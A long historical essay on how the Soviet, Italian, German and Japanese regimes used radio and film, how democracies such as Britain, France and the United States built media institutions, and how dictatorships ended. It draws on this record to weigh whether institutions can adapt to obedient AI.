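# Radio, film and twentieth-century dictatorships: what they show about whether institutions can adapt to obedient AI

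## How dictatorships used radio and film

Between the two world wars, the governments of the Soviet Union, Italy, Germany and Japan used radio and film to rule. They decided what went on the air and which films reached the cinemas, and they often arranged where people listened. Democracies responded to radio and film with regulators, public broadcasters and rules to protect a plural press. Some people now cite this history to argue that, because democracies adapted to mass media, they may also adapt to obedient AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its controller instructs, whether or not the instruction is good.

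Critics reply that foreign armies, not regulators, ended the worst of these regimes, and that a transmitter only carries a message that people must then act on, whereas AI can act on its own. Some contemporaries also doubted that democracy had mastered the new media. The novelist Aldous Huxley had imagined a scientifically managed dictatorship in 1931. In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), he judged that his prophecies were coming true early, and that freedom seemed to be "on the wane" even in the democracies.

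Household radio sets could only receive, so whoever controlled a country's transmitters controlled everything its own stations sent. Between the wars, governments usually held that control by licensing transmitters. Listeners commonly paid a fee for their sets as well, so there are subscriber counts to compare. In a state broadcaster, the government directs the content and staff, while a public broadcaster runs on public money but is legally separate from the government of the day. Legal form alone does not show which kind a broadcaster is. Italy's was a private company and Japan's was an association funded by listeners' fees, but both worked as state broadcasters by the late 1930s.

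### The Soviet Union

The Bolsheviks seized power in 1917 with newspapers, leaflets and speakers. Radio was not yet a mass medium, and a 1954 CIA study found no practical broadcasting of voice or music before the revolution. The new government quickly made use of film. During the civil war it sent trains carrying projectors, pamphlets and party speakers into the provinces, a practice the Bolsheviks called agitation, and in 1919 it nationalised the film industry. Sergei Eisenstein's *Battleship Potemkin* (1925), about a naval mutiny against the tsar, is the best-known film to come out of that system.

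Radio took longer to develop. *How Russia Learned to Listen* (Lovell, 2011) dates the first Russian voice transmission to February 1919, when listeners in Moscow picked up an engineer speaking from Nizhny Novgorod. Loudspeakers in Moscow carried a "spoken newspaper" in June 1921, but regular programmes began only in the autumn of 1924, seven years after the revolution. The country was poor, and electric power hardly reached beyond a few large cities.

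The Soviet Union used wired relays to make up for its shortage of radio sets. A local exchange picked up the Moscow programme with one receiver, amplified it, and sent it along wires to anywhere from dozens to thousands of small loudspeakers. A loudspeaker cost far less than a receiver, but its owner could not tune it to another station, so whoever ran the exchange chose the programme for every listener on the line. According to the CIA study, the original motive was probably economic, since the method saved scarce equipment and avoided electrical noise in industrial towns, and the political advantage helped keep it in use.

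Wired listening points spread quickly during the First Five-Year Plan, the Soviet industrialisation drive that began in 1928. In October 1928 the city of Nizhny Novgorod and its worker settlements had 343 of them and 4,667 private receivers. Across the surrounding region, Lovell reports, the number of points rose from just over 4,500 in October 1929 to nearly 44,000 two years later, or one for every 35 families. The poorer Chuvash republic had one for every 79 families. The newspaper *Izvestia* put the national total at 5 million wired loudspeakers in June 1941.

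The number of transmitters grew too, although the early counts differ. The Soviet Union Information Bureau reported 57 stations in March 1928, while the CIA study gives 23 for that year and does not reach 57 until 1932. The CIA study puts their combined power at 126.5 kilowatts in 1928 and 1,503 kilowatts in 1932. *Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026) reports that the signal covered more than 80% of the population by the 1930s.

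Before the war, most Soviet radio listening was collective and took place in village reading rooms, workers' clubs, barracks and city squares rather than at home. For one revolutionary holiday in the 1920s, the Moscow trade unions claimed to have gathered more than 30,000 workers in clubs to hear two operas, a trade union concert and a speech by the party leader Lev Kamenev. Lovell describes early Soviet radio as a technological extension of agitation, and Dziga Vertov's film *Enthusiasm* (1930) links the two by cutting back and forth between broadcasters and face-to-face speakers.

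In November 1933 the Soviet government put all broadcasting, including wired exchanges, under one national committee. Editors wrote every political message in advance, and stations broadcast it word for word after superiors approved it. During the purges, citizens and local officials learned from these broadcasts which groups now counted as enemies, so Mehmood and colleagues argue that radio's importance plausibly went beyond persuasion. Private sets stayed rare. Soviet figures reported after the war in TIME's *Radio* work out to one set for every 36 people, compared with one for every 2.3 in the United States.

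### Italy

Benito Mussolini became prime minister in October 1922, when Italy had no regularly operating broadcast transmitter. A royal decree of February 1923 reserved broadcasting to the state, which could grant a company an exclusive concession. The first such company, URI, began broadcasting from Rome in October 1924. Its successor, EIAR, received a 25-year concession in 1927. Private shareholders owned EIAR, but the government had to approve its president and managing director and strictly regulated political programmes.

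Mussolini distrusted radio at first, and for some years his regime made little use of it. The schedule was mostly music and light entertainment. News bulletins started in January 1929 because the government insisted on them. Clear propaganda rose from 22% of programmes in 1931 to only 33% in 1938.

The audience was also small. EIAR had 40,678 subscribers in 1927, about 800,000 in 1937 and 1.2 million in 1940. The government pressed manufacturers to make a cheap set, and in May 1937 they brought out the Radiobalilla at 430 lire. Film reached Italians sooner. The Istituto Luce, a film institute that the state took over in 1925, made newsreels and documentaries, and from 1926 the law required cinemas to show them before the main feature. In the late 1920s, a villager was much more likely to see Mussolini on a screen than to hear him on a radio at home.

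### Germany

Germany had a large radio audience before the Nazi dictatorship began. In 1923 and 1924 the postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies. The country had 16,000 subscribers in May 1924, more than 460,000 by that December, and almost 5 million at the end of 1933. The governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air.

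The Nazis had little access to German radio until President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, counted political appearances on the radio. Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, spoke 16 times in the five weeks up to the election of 5 March. Nazi officials as a whole appeared 28 times in that campaign, compared with four times in the preceding ten years.

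On 13 March 1933 the government created a Ministry for Public Enlightenment and Propaganda under Joseph Goebbels, with authority over the press, film, music and literature as well as radio. In *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry* (1933), Goebbels said the aim was the spiritual mobilisation of the population. Reich stations replaced the regional companies, and managers dismissed employees they thought unreliable. The Nazis did not have complete control of radio until the autumn.

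Goebbels then set out to enlarge the audience. In August 1933 he opened a radio exhibition in Berlin with a speech published as *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power* (Goebbels, 1933). He promised to centralise radio and double the number of listeners, and he presented the People's Receiver (*Volksempfänger*), a cheap set that industry had built at his request. According to German History Intersections' *Radio*, it cost 76 marks, about two weeks' average pay, which was still a lot for a poorer household. A later model cost 35 marks. The ministry also exempted more people from the monthly fee of 2 marks. The share of German households with a set rose from a third in 1934 to 65% by 1938.

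Unlike a Soviet wired loudspeaker, the People's Receiver had a tuning dial. To save money, its makers left out shortwave and marked only German stations on the scale (and Austrian ones after the annexation of 1938), but an owner with an outdoor aerial could still pick up foreign stations after dark. The regime relied on the police to prevent this. From the outbreak of war in 1939, listening to a foreign station was a crime, and in the later war years it could bring a death sentence.

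People often listened in groups. Nazi Party "wireless wardens" helped to install communal sets, organised listening sessions and reported neighbours who tuned in to foreign stations. Eugen Hadamovsky, a senior Nazi radio official, wrote of loudspeakers over sports fields, streets, factories and barracks. His *Propaganda and National Power* (1933) describes radio's mission as "the formation of national will". Goebbels was more careful to avoid boring listeners and wanted room for games, jokes and music, provided they at least did not hinder the government's work.

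The ministry also supervised film scripts and casts, and anyone who worked in the industry had to belong to an official film chamber. Leni Riefenstahl's *Triumph of the Will* (1935) was a full-length documentary about a party rally, and the feature film *Jud Süß* (1940) was an antisemitic costume drama. Newsreels reached people who had no radio at home. The newsreel *Deulig Tonwoche* (1933), which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum preserves, advertised radio to cinema audiences by showing Goebbels's speech at the radio exhibition, with the People's Receiver on display. A 13-minute cartoon of 1937 also promoted radio. In it, a walking radio set travels to a backward village whose farms produce less than anyone else's.

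### Japan

During the 1930s, Japan's army officers, ministers and officials tightened their hold on existing institutions, including the broadcaster. No party seized the state from outside. Sixty-four companies had applied for radio licences in 1924, but the communications minister chose non-profit bodies funded by listeners' fees over private stations. Three stations, in Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya, began broadcasting in 1925, and the government merged them in 1926 into one national association, NHK, supervised by the Ministry of Communications. Its signal reached almost the whole country by 1929, and Japan had more than 1.4 million receivers in 1932.

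Early Japanese radio programmes were school baseball, educational talks and, from 1928, daily exercises to music. From 1930 NHK also put up "radio towers" in parks. These were concrete, wood or stone housings, three to five metres high, with a receiver and speakers inside. They were built to make radio popular and, with little alteration, became part of wartime mobilisation. When young army officers mutinied in Tokyo in February 1936, the government broadcast appeals to the rebels, which helped to end the revolt and convinced officials of radio's value to the state. In wartime the government withheld the worst news from listeners. The Film Law of 1939 gave it similar control over cinema by requiring studios to submit scripts before shooting.

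### Winning, consolidating and keeping power

A movement can use media to win office, to remove its rivals once in office, or to keep control after they are gone. People who cite the 1930s as a warning about technology often don't distinguish between these uses.

Radio did very little to help these dictatorships win power. The Bolsheviks and Mussolini took power before radio had an audience, and the Nazis became the largest party in Germany after four radio appearances. At an exhibition in August 1933, Goebbels said that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, "without the radio and the airplane". His point about using power is plausible, but his claim about taking it does not fit the record of who had access to radio before 30 January 1933. As a propaganda minister speaking at a trade fair, he also had good reason to exaggerate radio's importance. Albert Speer, Hitler's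 armaments minister, made a similar claim as a defendant at Nuremberg, where it suited his defence to say that radio and loudspeakers had deprived 80 million people of independent thought.

Radio played a larger part in consolidating power in Germany than in Italy or Russia. Hitler was chancellor and controlled the radio for five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete, and by the summer he had outlawed those parties. Those five weeks fit better under consolidation than under winning power because he was campaigning as head of government with a state radio service, although votes were still at stake. Italy had barely any radio listeners during the comparable years, from 1922 to about 1926, and the regime in Russia relied on film, print and speakers.

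All four regimes used radio to keep power, and the large audience figures date from their time in power. Adena and colleagues similarly divide their German data by who controlled the content, because radio's effect on Nazi support changed with that control. The interwar record therefore offers more evidence on how rulers used a medium they already controlled than on how outsiders might use one to gain power.

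### Dates, 1917 to 1950

- **1917**: The Bolsheviks take power in Russia.
- **1919**: First Russian voice transmission; the Soviet government nationalises film.
- **1922**: Mussolini becomes prime minister of Italy.
- **1923**: Regular broadcasting starts in Germany.
- **1924**: Regular broadcasting starts in Italy and the Soviet Union.
- **1925**: Broadcasting starts in Japan; Mussolini declares open dictatorship.
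- **1926**: The Japanese government merges the three stations into NHK.
- **1927**: EIAR takes over Italian broadcasting.
- **1928**: The First Five-Year Plan begins, and with it the rapid spread of Soviet wired loudspeakers.
- **1933**: Hitler becomes chancellor (30 January); last competitive election (5 March); propaganda ministry (13 March); People's Receiver (18 August).
- **1936**: Army mutiny in Tokyo; Stalin's Great Terror begins and runs into 1938.
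- **1937**: The Radiobalilla goes on sale in Italy.
- **1939**: War in Europe; Germany criminalises listening to foreign stations; Japan passes its Film Law.
- **1941**: Germany invades the Soviet Union, which has 5 million wired loudspeakers.
- **1943**: Mussolini falls; the Allies take over stations in southern Italy.
- **1944**: RAI replaces EIAR.
- **1945**: Germany surrenders in May; Emperor Hirohito announces Japan's surrender by radio on 15 August.
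- **1950**: A new law makes NHK independent of the government and opens Japanese radio to commercial stations.

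## The case that democracies adapted to mass media

The hopeful reading of this history is that democracies watched dictators exploit radio and film, and then built institutions that made both safe to live with. Institutional adaptation in this sense means changes in laws, agencies, professions and habits that limit the harm a new technology can do. The argument has four premises:

1. Mass media can serve a democracy as well as a dictatorship.
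2. Dictators were the first to exploit them systematically for political control.
3. Democracies then built institutions, such as public broadcasters, regulators and a plural press, that stopped any one ruler or party from controlling the media.
4. No established democracy has since fallen to broadcast propaganda.

If all four hold, institutions caught up with a technology that at first favoured dictators, and there is some reason to expect them to catch up with AI.

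Huxley wrote that mass communication is "neither good nor bad; it is simply a force". He thought the press, radio and cinema could be indispensable to democracy or among a dictator's strongest weapons, depending on their use. In *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2024) argues that Roman emperors may have dreamed of total control but had no means of exercising it, and that the technology that enabled large-scale democracy "also made large-scale totalitarianism possible". In an essay quoted in the Next Big Idea Club's *NEXUS (Part 1)*, he adds that large democracies "became feasible only after" the newspaper, the telegraph and the radio. If that is right, large democracies could not have protected themselves by doing without mass media and had to find rules for them instead.

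Neither Huxley nor Harari accepts the hopeful conclusion. Huxley thought democratic institutions had worked "not too badly" in Western Europe and America, but he also saw an "economic censorship" there, because the cost of paper, presses and syndicated news had driven most small newspapers out of business and left the rest to a few big owners. Harari compares the present strains on democracy with those of the 1960s and sees "no guarantee that democracies will pass the new test".

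Broadcasting was also not an even-handed medium. Revolutions in Communication (2025) cites the historian Melvin Kranzberg's dictum that technology is neither good nor bad, "nor is it neutral". Broadcasting sends one signal from a transmitter to everyone in range, which suits a single speaker at the centre. Engelsberg Ideas' *After the Eighth Great Power* notes that interwar coup plotters targeted the radio station straight after the presidential palace, and that radio and television helped both democratic and authoritarian governments centralise public debate. According to Turner (2019), in *Machine Politics*, most people in Ronald Reagan's day shared his belief that newer, less centralised communications would advance freedom. None of this refutes the first premise, but it makes the argument depend more on the third, because if broadcasting favours whoever controls the centre, democracy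 depends on the rules about who may control it.

### The BBC

The BBC is the usual example of such rules. In 1922 the British Post Office, which licensed all wireless transmission, had applications from many manufacturers and did not want to choose among them, so it pressed them to form one company. The British Broadcasting Company began daily programmes that November. Listeners paid the Post Office ten shillings a year for a licence, and the company received part of the money. This arrangement formally resembled that of URI, Italy's first broadcasting company. The economist Ronald Coase studied the British arrangement as a monopoly in *British Broadcasting* (1950).

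The government appointed two committees to decide what should follow. Sir Frederick Sykes's committee reported in 1923 on broadcasting's organisation, finance and administration, and the Earl of Crawford's reported on 3 March 1926, according to Terra Media's *Official British media reports*. Hansard records ministers telling the Commons that November that the Crawford committee wanted the company's licence to end and no "similar body composed of persons who represent particular interests" to replace it. Set makers' interest in selling sets did not guarantee good programmes.

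The committee did not want a government department to run the service either. It proposed that the Postmaster-General, a minister, keep ultimate responsibility while a semi-public body ran the service from day to day as trustee for the national interest. The Lords debated this plan in December 1926 (Hansard, 1926). The Postmaster-General had used the same idea of a trustee when he sent the draft charter to the Lord Chancellor on 19 November (The National Archives, *Letter to Lord Chancellor on the granting of a Royal Charter*, 1926). He preferred a royal charter to an Act of Parliament because he did not want the public to see the new corporation as a creature of Parliament.

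The British Broadcasting Corporation opened on 1 January 1927 with the staff and manager, John Reith, of its predecessor company, and EBSCO's account of the founding calls it "not a radical departure" from what came before. Although it was a public broadcaster, ministers chose its governors and could require it to carry official announcements or forbid it to carry particular material. Until March 1928 the Post Office barred it from broadcasting on controversial matters.

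The General Strike had already tested the company's independence. From 3 to 12 May 1926, two months after Crawford reported and before there was a charter, trade unions stopped much of British industry in support of the coal miners. Printers stopped most newspapers too, and the company's bulletins became the main source of national news. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, wanted the government to take over the company, but the cabinet decided not to. Reith kept the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air, and for several days also refused to broadcast an appeal for a settlement by the Archbishop of Canterbury. He let the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, broadcast from Reith's house. Reith wrote in his diary that ministers did not need to commandeer the company because they could trust it not to be really impartial.

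Defenders of the BBC can point out that the government could have seized it during the 1926 General Strike but did not. That precedent mattered, but Reith protected the BBC's independence partly by not using the company against the government. The strike is therefore weak evidence of what the BBC would have done against a government determined to control it.

The BBC's independence seems to have grown by habit afterwards. Canadian commissioners who studied the BBC around 1951, in a report held by Library and Archives Canada, found that "in practice" ministers did not interfere with programmes, and that licence fees had brought in more than £12 million in 1949. A British committee's report, summarised in *The Future of Sound Radio and Television in the UK* (1962), treated independence from the government as an established principle. Commercial television had by then ended the BBC's television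 monopoly, in 1955. But the BBC's charter expires and ministers must renew it. Each charter review gives the public a chance to correct the BBC, but also lets the government threaten it. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Review of the BBC's Royal Charter* (2005) counted seven earlier reviews, and the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that MPs were taking evidence on another in May 2026.

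### Newspapers after 1944

The second example comes from the press, where France went furthest. During the German occupation most French newspapers had either closed or published under German or Vichy censorship. In 1944 Charles de Gaulle's provisional government issued ordinances to remake the industry. One closed every title that had started after the armistice of June 1940, and every older one that had kept publishing for more than 15 days after the occupation reached its part of France. *Le Figaro* had stopped in time and came back. *Le Temps* had stopped a few days too late, and a new paper, *Le Monde*, took over its building. The ordinance of 26 August 1944 required newspapers to publish their print runs and the names of their owners, banned owners from hiding behind front men, and barred anyone from directing more than one daily.

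The closures changed who owned the French press almost immediately, but the ownership rules had less effect. Paris had 28 dailies in 1946 and 14 by 1952, as readership fell and costs rose. The publisher Robert Hersant built up a large chain from the 1950s, and when he bought *Le Figaro* in 1975, the authorities did not enforce the one-daily rule against him. In 1986 Parliament replaced that rule with a 30% cap on an owner's share of national daily circulation.

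The same provisional government that broke up the press also made radio a state monopoly, and French ministers of information were still shaping the television news in the 1960s. For about two decades, France was a democracy with, in effect, a state broadcaster. That broadcaster even helped defend the republic in April 1961, when four generals attempted a coup in Algiers and seized the radio station there. De Gaulle's broadcast from Paris reached conscripts on their transistor radios and helped turn them against the plotters. A democracy can evidently survive for a while without the institution that the third premise treats as the main safeguard.

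Britain's inquiry was milder. After the National Union of Journalists complained that a few press chains were buying up newspapers, the government appointed a Royal Commission in 1947 under the philosopher Sir David Ross. It reported in 1949 that ownership was not concentrated enough to endanger the free expression of opinion. Its main proposal was a General Council of the Press, run by the industry. Proprietors did not set one up until 1953, after MPs threatened to legislate. The council had no members from outside the industry until the 1960s, and no legal power over owners. Newspapers kept closing, and by 1961 the government had appointed a second commission.

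In the United States, the Supreme Court did more about media ownership than any commission. It ruled in 1945 that freedom of the press did not exempt the Associated Press, the news agency, from antitrust law, because the First Amendment assumes the value of "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources". The Commission on Freedom of the Press, led by the educator Robert Hutchins, was a private body funded mostly by Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*. The media historian Victor Pickard describes its work in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One member, the lawyer Zechariah Chafee, said a main problem was "whether the giants should be slain or persuaded to be good". The commission considered more radical plans but chose persuasion. Its general report of 1947 shaped how generations of American journalists understood their duties, but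 it did not change who owned the press.

Pickard regards this as a defeat. He argues that industry campaigns that portrayed reform as communist left the country with light regulation and with standards of responsibility that media companies wrote for themselves. He favours structural reform, so he would count self-regulation as a failure. Someone more worried about the state could count the same outcome as a success, because a government with the power to break up publishers could use it to punish hostile ones. But on that view the commission's restraint protected democracy by leaving old arrangements alone, which is hard to call adaptation.

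### Whether the dates fit

The argument holds only if dictators exploited mass media first and democracies then responded. The BBC does not fit that order. The Crawford committee reported almost seven years before Hitler became chancellor. At the time, Italian radio was mostly music and Soviet programmes had been regular for about 18 months. American licensing took its lasting form in 1927, largely because stations were interfering with each other's signals. Both systems were responses to interference and commercial rivalry.

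Their founders had thought about politics, though. Sykes's committee argued in 1923 that the state should keep control of something with so much potential power over public opinion. A committee from the BBC's founding period, which Briefly's *Public broadcasting* quotes at second hand, held that broadcasting had "such great propaganda power" that only a public corporation could be trusted with it. This looks more like foresight than adaptation. That may even be better news for people worried about a new technology, since officials recognised a danger and acted before they had seen its worst effects.

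Measures from the 1940s fit the required order much better. The French ordinances were a direct response to occupation and collaboration. American reformers also had fascism in mind, and Pickard quotes a Black veteran who wrote to the radio regulator that racist programmes were "the Hitler pattern". But the American reforms mostly failed, and the French ownership rules went largely unenforced. France could also remake its press only after Allied armies had driven the Germans out. The rebuilt broadcasters of West Germany and Japan are better examples of lasting change in response to dictatorship, but they too followed military defeat.

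Defenders of the argument reply that institutions built for other reasons can still protect democracy. An independent broadcaster can keep a would-be dictator from controlling the air even if its founders were only trying to prevent radio interference. The BBC kept the British fascist leader Oswald Mosley off the air from the mid-1930s, and his party never won a seat in Parliament.

The reply has some merit, but German radio had also kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air until January 1933, so keeping extremists off the air cannot explain why the two countries diverged. A broadcaster faces a harder test when the leader of an extremist movement heads the government. The BBC has not faced that test, because no British prime minister has ever tried to end democracy. The reply also weakens the case for adaptation. If the protection was a by-product of decisions about interference and patents,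 it does not show that democracies can see what a dictator has done with a technology and respond in time, which is the ability people hope to rely on with AI.

### Whether survival since 1945 is evidence

No established democracy has since fallen to broadcast propaganda, but this is weak evidence that the new institutions worked, because the interwar dictatorships, which arose before those institutions existed, did not come to power by radio either. The argument is stronger if it concerns what happens after a would-be dictator takes office. Hitler got real use from radio in his first weeks as chancellor, and an independent broadcaster would matter most at that point.

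In an interview with Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari gives his explanation of why democracy outlasted its rivals. He says that the Soviet Union sent too much information to one centre, where officials could not process it and nobody could correct their mistakes, while the United States spread decisions among many people and could replace those who got them wrong. Free media are part of that system of correction, along with courts and elections, but his account is mainly about economic performance and has little to do with broadcasting rules. Ball (2024), in *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, objects that Harari's own telling of the Cold War suggests many factors besides information were at work.

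Harari also names Russia and Venezuela as places where voters gave power to a leader who then would not give it up. Once the government controls the courts and the media, he argues, it can easily manipulate elections. Russia was never an established democracy, but Venezuela had held competitive elections for forty years before Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. Broadcast propaganda alone did not end its democracy, and a defender of the fourth premise can always say that Venezuela was not established enough. But in 2007 the government used an ordinary power of a broadcasting regulator, declining to renew a licence, to take the country's most-watched opposition channel, RCTV, off the public airwaves. It accused the channel's owner of backing a 2002 coup attempt.

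## The case that armies ended the dictatorships

Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and imperial Japan all ended through military defeat. Soviet troops took Berlin. Italy's king dismissed Mussolini fifteen days after the Allies landed in Sicily. Japan surrendered after a naval blockade, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. Critics of the hopeful reading conclude that these defeats are evidence about military and industrial strength, and provide little evidence about whether democracies can adapt to a technology that helps dictators. They reason that an institution like the BBC, whatever its charter, would not have removed Hitler if he had never gone to war.

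The critics are right about those three regimes, but it doesn't follow that dictatorships end only through war, or that no democracy ever beat a would-be dictator on its own.

### How eight dictatorships ended or survived

Most regimes do not end through defeat by a foreign army. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016, and the most common endings were coups and changes that the rulers themselves guided. Only a minority of autocratic breakdowns from 1946 to 2010 led to democracy, according to Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), who recorded every such breakdown in countries of more than a million people.

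The eight cases below are famous ones, not a random sample.

| Regime | How it ended or survived | War | Succession and economy | Domestic institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933–45 | Allied armies occupied the whole country | Decisive | Hitler killed himself days before the surrender | Army officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed |
| Italy, 1922–43 | The king dismissed Mussolini, who then led a German-backed state in the north until 1945 | Decisive | Wartime shortages and strikes weakened the regime | The Fascist Grand Council and the king removed Mussolini |
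| Japan, 1932–45 | Surrender, then American occupation | Decisive | The blockade cut off imports; the emperor stayed | The emperor broke a deadlock among his ministers over surrender |
| Spain, 1939–75 | Franco died in office; free elections followed in 1977 | No part in the ending | Succession was decisive, after years of economic growth | Franco's own parliament voted to make way for an elected one |
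| Portugal, 1926–74 | Army officers staged a coup | Colonial wars in Africa turned officers against the regime | Salazar's successor, in office from 1968, would not end the wars | The army brought the regime down |
| Soviet bloc, to 1989–91 | Communist governments gave up power or fell to protests; the Soviet Union broke up | No invasion, but heavy military spending | Gorbachev took over in 1985; stagnation and debt mattered a great deal | Party reformers, new elections and the Soviet republics' governments |
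| China, since 1949 | Still in power | No war since has threatened the regime | It survived Mao's death in 1976; growth followed the reforms of 1978 | The army crushed the protests of 1989 |
| North Korea, since 1948 | Still in power | Chinese troops saved it in 1950 | Power passed from father to son in 1994 and 2011; it survived a famine | No institution independent of the ruling family |

Even among the Axis powers, domestic institutions made some difference. Italy still had a king who could dismiss a prime minister, and he dismissed Mussolini hours after the Grand Council, the Fascist party's highest body, voted against him. Germany had no separate head of state who could dismiss Hitler, because Hitler had taken over the presidency when Hindenburg died in August 1934. But the Italian king had kept Mussolini in office for 21 years and acted only when Italy was losing the war.

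Spain and Portugal stayed out of the Second World War, and their dictatorships outlived Hitler's by about 30 years. No foreign army ended either of them. Portuguese officers rebelled in April 1974, using songs on the radio as their signal to move. In Spain, King Juan Carlos, whom Franco had chosen as his heir, appointed a prime minister who got the old parliament to approve free elections.

The Soviet bloc is the hardest case for the view that only armies end dictatorships. Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and Soviet-led forces ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, but Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops to save those countries' Communist governments in 1989. Economic failure mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, since North Korea's rulers kept control through a far worse collapse in the 1990s. Much depended on whether rulers would order soldiers to shoot,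 and whether the soldiers would obey. On 4 June 1989, Poland's Communists lost badly in a partly free election while the Chinese army was clearing protesters from the centre of Beijing.

### Which democracies survived by their own means

Countries that were already democracies, had mass media and faced a movement with a real chance of ending democracy are a better test of democratic adaptation than the fall of foreign dictatorships. The test is how many of them remained democracies without the help of foreign troops. It excludes democracies that faced no serious challenger, and it does not count a democracy as a failure if it fell only because a stronger neighbour invaded.

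Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, counted 44 periods of democracy around the world between 1918 and 1939. Their definition was loose and required only genuinely competitive elections. Twenty-seven of the 44 broke down before 1939 and 17 lasted until then. Their list of 27 countries in Europe and the former British settler colonies, combined with what happened in the war, gives this count:

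- **Fell from within (12):** Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Spain and Yugoslavia.
- **Fell to a foreign power (6):** Czechoslovakia in 1938–39, and Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France in 1940.
- **Did not fall (9):** Australia, Canada, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

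Some of these entries are debatable. Spain's democracy fell in a civil war in which Germany and Italy armed the winning side. The French parliament voted full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain in July 1940, but only after the German army had beaten France. All six countries that fell to foreign powers had elected governments again by 1946, because Allied armies had driven the Germans out. Czechoslovakia lost its democracy again in a Communist takeover in 1948.

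Democracy did not break down from within in any of the 12 countries that had held democratic elections for at least ten years before the First World War. Of the 15 newer democracies, only Czechoslovakia, Finland and Sweden avoided such a breakdown. Cornell and colleagues conclude that established democracies were almost immune to the crises of the period. They credit wealth, civil society and long constitutional experience, along with parties that worked together and kept their voters. In Denmark, three of the four main parties agreed on a large economic package on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, and the Danish Nazis won only 1.9% of the vote in 1939. Parties, civil society and constitutional traditions are institutions in the broad sense, but most of them were older than radio, so they are poor evidence of adaptation to it.

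The test also requires a serious challenger, and most of the survivors never had one. Capoccia's *Defence of democracy against the extreme right in inter-war Europe* measured the threat by the largest share of lower-house seats that extremist parties held between 1919 and 1939. Extremists held about a third of the seats in Finland in 1930–31 and in Czechoslovakia after the 1935 election, and a little under a quarter in Belgium from 1936. All three democracies held off their own extremists.

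Finland is the strongest example of a democracy that survived by its own means, although it shut a whole party out of public life. The Lapua Movement, a violent far-right group with friends in the conservative establishment, pushed parliament into banning the Communists. When Lapua supporters took up arms in early 1932, President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud used emergency powers from those anti-Communist laws against them and went on the radio to tell them to go home. The army's chief of staff resisted pressure from fellow officers to side with the rebels, and the government outlawed the movement.

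When Léon Degrelle, leader of Belgium's fascist-inspired Rexists, stood in a Brussels by-election in April 1937, every other party, including the Communists, backed his opponent, Paul van Zeeland. Degrelle lost heavily and his movement declined. Czechoslovakia's government still had a democratic majority when Britain and France agreed at Munich in 1938 to let Hitler take the country's border regions.

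Finland and Czechoslovakia had unusually strong laws against extremists, but Germany had such laws too. In *Defending Democracy*, Capoccia puts more weight on the moderate parties closest to the extremists. In the three democracies that survived, these parties stayed in coalition with the centre, and heads of state supported them. In Italy and Germany, important parts of these parties allied with the extremists, believing they would be the senior partner.

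Capoccia also shows that extremist parties rarely took power from outside. Of 22 European countries that were democracies around 1920, only Italy and Germany fell that way. In ten others, including Poland, Austria and Latvia, people already in government or close to it suspended democracy from above, often to keep extremists out. A common fear about AI is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Such a coup would look more like these ten cases than like Hitler's rise.

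It is hard to generalise from so few cases. In Capoccia's comparison of democracies that faced strong challenges, three survived and two were taken over. If the Finnish army had gone over to Lapua, those numbers would have been reversed. All 12 of the older democracies survived, but that would still happen about one time in twenty if each had run a 22% risk of collapse. Their outcomes were also not independent, since they shared trade, allies and political traditions.

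Selection effects hide some of the institutions' successes and exaggerate others. Counting seats misses some successes because a country whose parties or broadcasters kept extremists small looks like one that never faced a challenge. Denmark's low extremist vote, for example, could mean that the country was safe all along or that its politicians made it safe. The countries that built independent broadcasters and regulators, meanwhile, were mostly old, rich democracies that would probably have survived without them.

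### Whether foreign broadcasts weakened dictatorships

Democracies also tried to reach dictators' subjects directly. In 1989 Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station in Munich, estimated from surveys that 53% of adults in Eastern Europe listened to it. *More than "Soul Catchers"* reports that some historians from the region have used such figures to credit the broadcasts with part of the collapse of communism. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2023), Václav Havel and Boris Yeltsin, two of the region's new leaders, praised the American stations, and Estonia's foreign minister nominated them for the 1991 Nobel Peace Prize.

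Large audiences and politicians' gratitude don't show that the broadcasts changed anything, since people who disliked their government were more likely to tune in. Natural experiments, which compare places or people whose exposure differed by chance, provide better evidence.

Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (*War of the Waves*, 2020) studied the BBC's Italian service during the German occupation of 1943–45. At night the BBC's medium-wave signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots alter that layer, so reception rose and fell from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. The researchers calculated the signal strength in 5,873 municipalities and compared each municipality with itself over time, after removing changes common to all of them in a given month.

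They had no monthly record of resistance, so they counted Nazi and fascist reprisals against it. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the signal led to 0.16 more reprisals per town per month, compared with an average of 0.05. This is a large effect, but reprisals are an imperfect measure of resistance because some commanders retaliated more readily than others.

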